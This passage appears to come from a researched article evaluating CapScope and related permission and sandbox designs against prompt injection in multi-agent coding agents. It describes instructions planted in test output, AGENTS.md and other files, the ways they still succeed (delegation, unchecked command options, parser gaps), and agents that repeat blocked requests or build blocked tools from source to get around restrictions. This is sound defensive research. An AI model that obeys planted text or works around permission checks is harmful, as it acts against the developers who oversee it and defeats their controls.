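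The helper runs `pytest`, which it has permission to do. But someone has planted text in a test file, so the output includes text calling for a change to `src/login.py`. The helper's model mistakes this text for an instruction and requests the edit.

The file is ordinary source code inside the workspace, so a typical denylist or path check would allow the edit. A policy written for this task but shared by all the agents would allow it too, because the repair requires writing to `src`. CapScope blocks the edit because the helper has no write permission, but the repair agent can still correct `src/prices.py`.

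The planted text could still succeed in two ways. If the repair agent had permission for all of `src` and read the text itself, it could make the edit. Alternatively, the helper might report the request to the coordinating agent, which could then delegate it as a new subtask with permission to write `src/login.py`. That permission is below the ceiling, so the harness would grant it.

### The 300 runs

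Bouras and colleagues tested the design on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They planted an instruction in one of five places: the README, a project instruction file called `AGENTS.md`, a skill file (a reusable prompt), a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to perform an ordinary project action that was unnecessary for the repair, and a marker on disk showed whether the action had run. All runs used the model Qwen3.5-flash and the same division of work among four agents. They tested each combination of project and location three times under each of the four authorization conditions, for 75 runs per condition.

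| Condition | Injected action ran | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed denylist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy written for the task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The paper counts blocked attempts only for CapScope, where the model requested the injected action in 34 runs and the harness blocked every attempt in 31 of them. In the other conditions, the action may be absent from a run because the model never tried it.

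Blocking accounts for only part of the difference between CapScope and no restrictions. The model must have requested the action in at least 47 runs without restrictions, compared with 34 under CapScope, and the paper does not explain why. If CapScope had blocked nothing, the action could have run 34 times, about as often as under the shared policy, so the drop from 34 to 3 is the best measure of what the permission check achieved.

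If the runs were independent, the true rate could be from about 1 to 11% for CapScope and from about 33 to 56% for the shared policy, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could easily explain the four-run difference in completed repairs between CapScope and no restrictions.

The results are much weaker evidence about other projects and attackers. The runs covered five easy repairs and one model, and the researchers did not tailor the planted text to CapScope. An attacker who knew the design could request something that the agent reading the text was allowed to do. All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, which the coordinating agent normally reads. Attacks through that file succeeded in 3 of 15 runs, so the overall rate of 3 in 75 could greatly understate the success rate of an attacker who can choose where to put the text.

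### A permitted call with a bad value

CapScope handles values that name the wrong resource well. In GhostApproval, for example, the linked file's canonical path would have been outside the agent's write permission, so the harness would have blocked the edit.

CapScope would probably not have stopped the flaw in Antigravity's file search. A harness would naturally register file search as a tool that reads, so CapScope would confirm only that the agent may read the folder. The search text is not a resource, so no permission applies to it, and the search program could still treat it as an option. CapScope depends on the harness correctly registering what each tool can do, and here the registration would have been wrong.

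Its command permissions have a similar weakness. Permission for `pytest` covers any command that begins with that word, whatever options follow. The harness also lets every agent use commands such as `grep` and `find`, which can read files outside the folders the agent has permission to read. Parser mismatches also remain possible, because the shell interprets the command again after the check. *ParseGap* (2026) found that all eight production agents it studied, including Codex and Cline, pass approved command text to a shell.

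Other systems check where a value came from. PACT, the system in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), lets a web page supply the body of an email but not its recipient. In *AgentCap*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) combine this kind of check with capabilities. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in tasks such as banking and travel booking. The share of successful attacks fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points, respectively. Some of the remaining attacks used parameters that went unchecked because the policy had not marked them as sensitive.

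Knowing where a value came from doesn't stop a tool from parsing it as an option. Even a search for text the developer typed needs the `--` separator.

### What the sandbox has to add

CapScope checks a command before it starts and has no control over what the command does next. `pytest` runs the project's own code, so the helper, which has no write permission, could still run a test that changes files. The check also ignores redirections, which send a command's output to a file.

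An operating-system sandbox has to cover both. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built such a sandbox to test twelve coding agents. Most of the file system is read-only, network traffic goes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure, and every process the agent starts inherits the restrictions. For CapScope, the sandbox would also have to limit what commands can read and keep passwords and keys out of their environment.

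A single sandbox for the whole session would have the same problem as a shared policy, because letting the repair agent write in `src` would also let the helper's tests write there. The harness could instead build a sandbox for each agent from that agent's permissions. CapScope already expresses file permissions as folders, a form that Landlock and bubblewrap can enforce. The helper would still need a temporary folder, since test programs often write files as they run.

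### When the ceiling is too low

Seven repairs failed under CapScope. In two, the first step had left out the write permission that the repair needed. In two others, the helper proposed the right edit, but no agent with write permission received it. The remaining three had passing tests but reached the 15-minute limit. Refusals also took up time because the model often repeated its requests. It did so in 27 of the 34 runs in which it requested the injected action.

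Permissions for small repairs are relatively easy to predict. In longer tasks, an agent may discover which files or tools it needs only after it has started, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. There may also be no single correct ceiling. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) argues that a task can have several minimal sets of permissions. A developer might fix the discount in `src/prices.py` or in the code that calls it, and a ceiling that allows one repair can rule out the other.

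Models are not yet good at predicting permissions. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tested this on 120 tasks. According to Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, that study found that frontier models can withhold access a task needs while granting access it does not. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured both errors on 100 synthetic office tasks:

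| Model that predicts the permissions | Tasks missing a needed permission | Tasks given an unneeded permission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |
| Smaller model trained for this job | 21% | 23% |

Neither model is clearly better. The first would interrupt less work, and the second would leave a misled agent with less to misuse.

An agent that runs into a restriction may also waste a lot of money before it fails. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested, the agents' task completion rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and their costs rose by 16 to 167%. The agents rarely gave up early, and most of the additional failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. In two tasks the researchers examined closely, nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a blocked tool from source.

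These losses were concentrated in tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the policy and the researchers had to write a new one. The success rate on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, compared with a fall from 73.8% to 71.8% on tasks where the original solution still worked. A company could therefore find many of the tasks that a policy will disrupt by replaying known solutions under it before running any agent.

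Permissions can also change during a task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, which lets an agent request extra permissions from a list fixed in advance and withdraws them when the subtask ends. This allowed legitimate work that a fixed, narrow set of permissions had blocked. PORTICO also refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission after its subtask had ended, while a comparison system that never withdrew permissions allowed all ten. Someone still has to anticipate what the agent might need and write the list.

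CapScope can also ask the developer instead of blocking a call, but the researchers turned this option off for the test. Asking could have saved the two repairs that lacked a write permission. But the developer could also have been asked about the injected action in the 31 runs where CapScope blocked it. Judging by Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the developer would often have approved it. The prompt should at least name the agent and its subtask, because a developer is more likely to question an edit to the login code if it comes from an agent that was only supposed to run tests.
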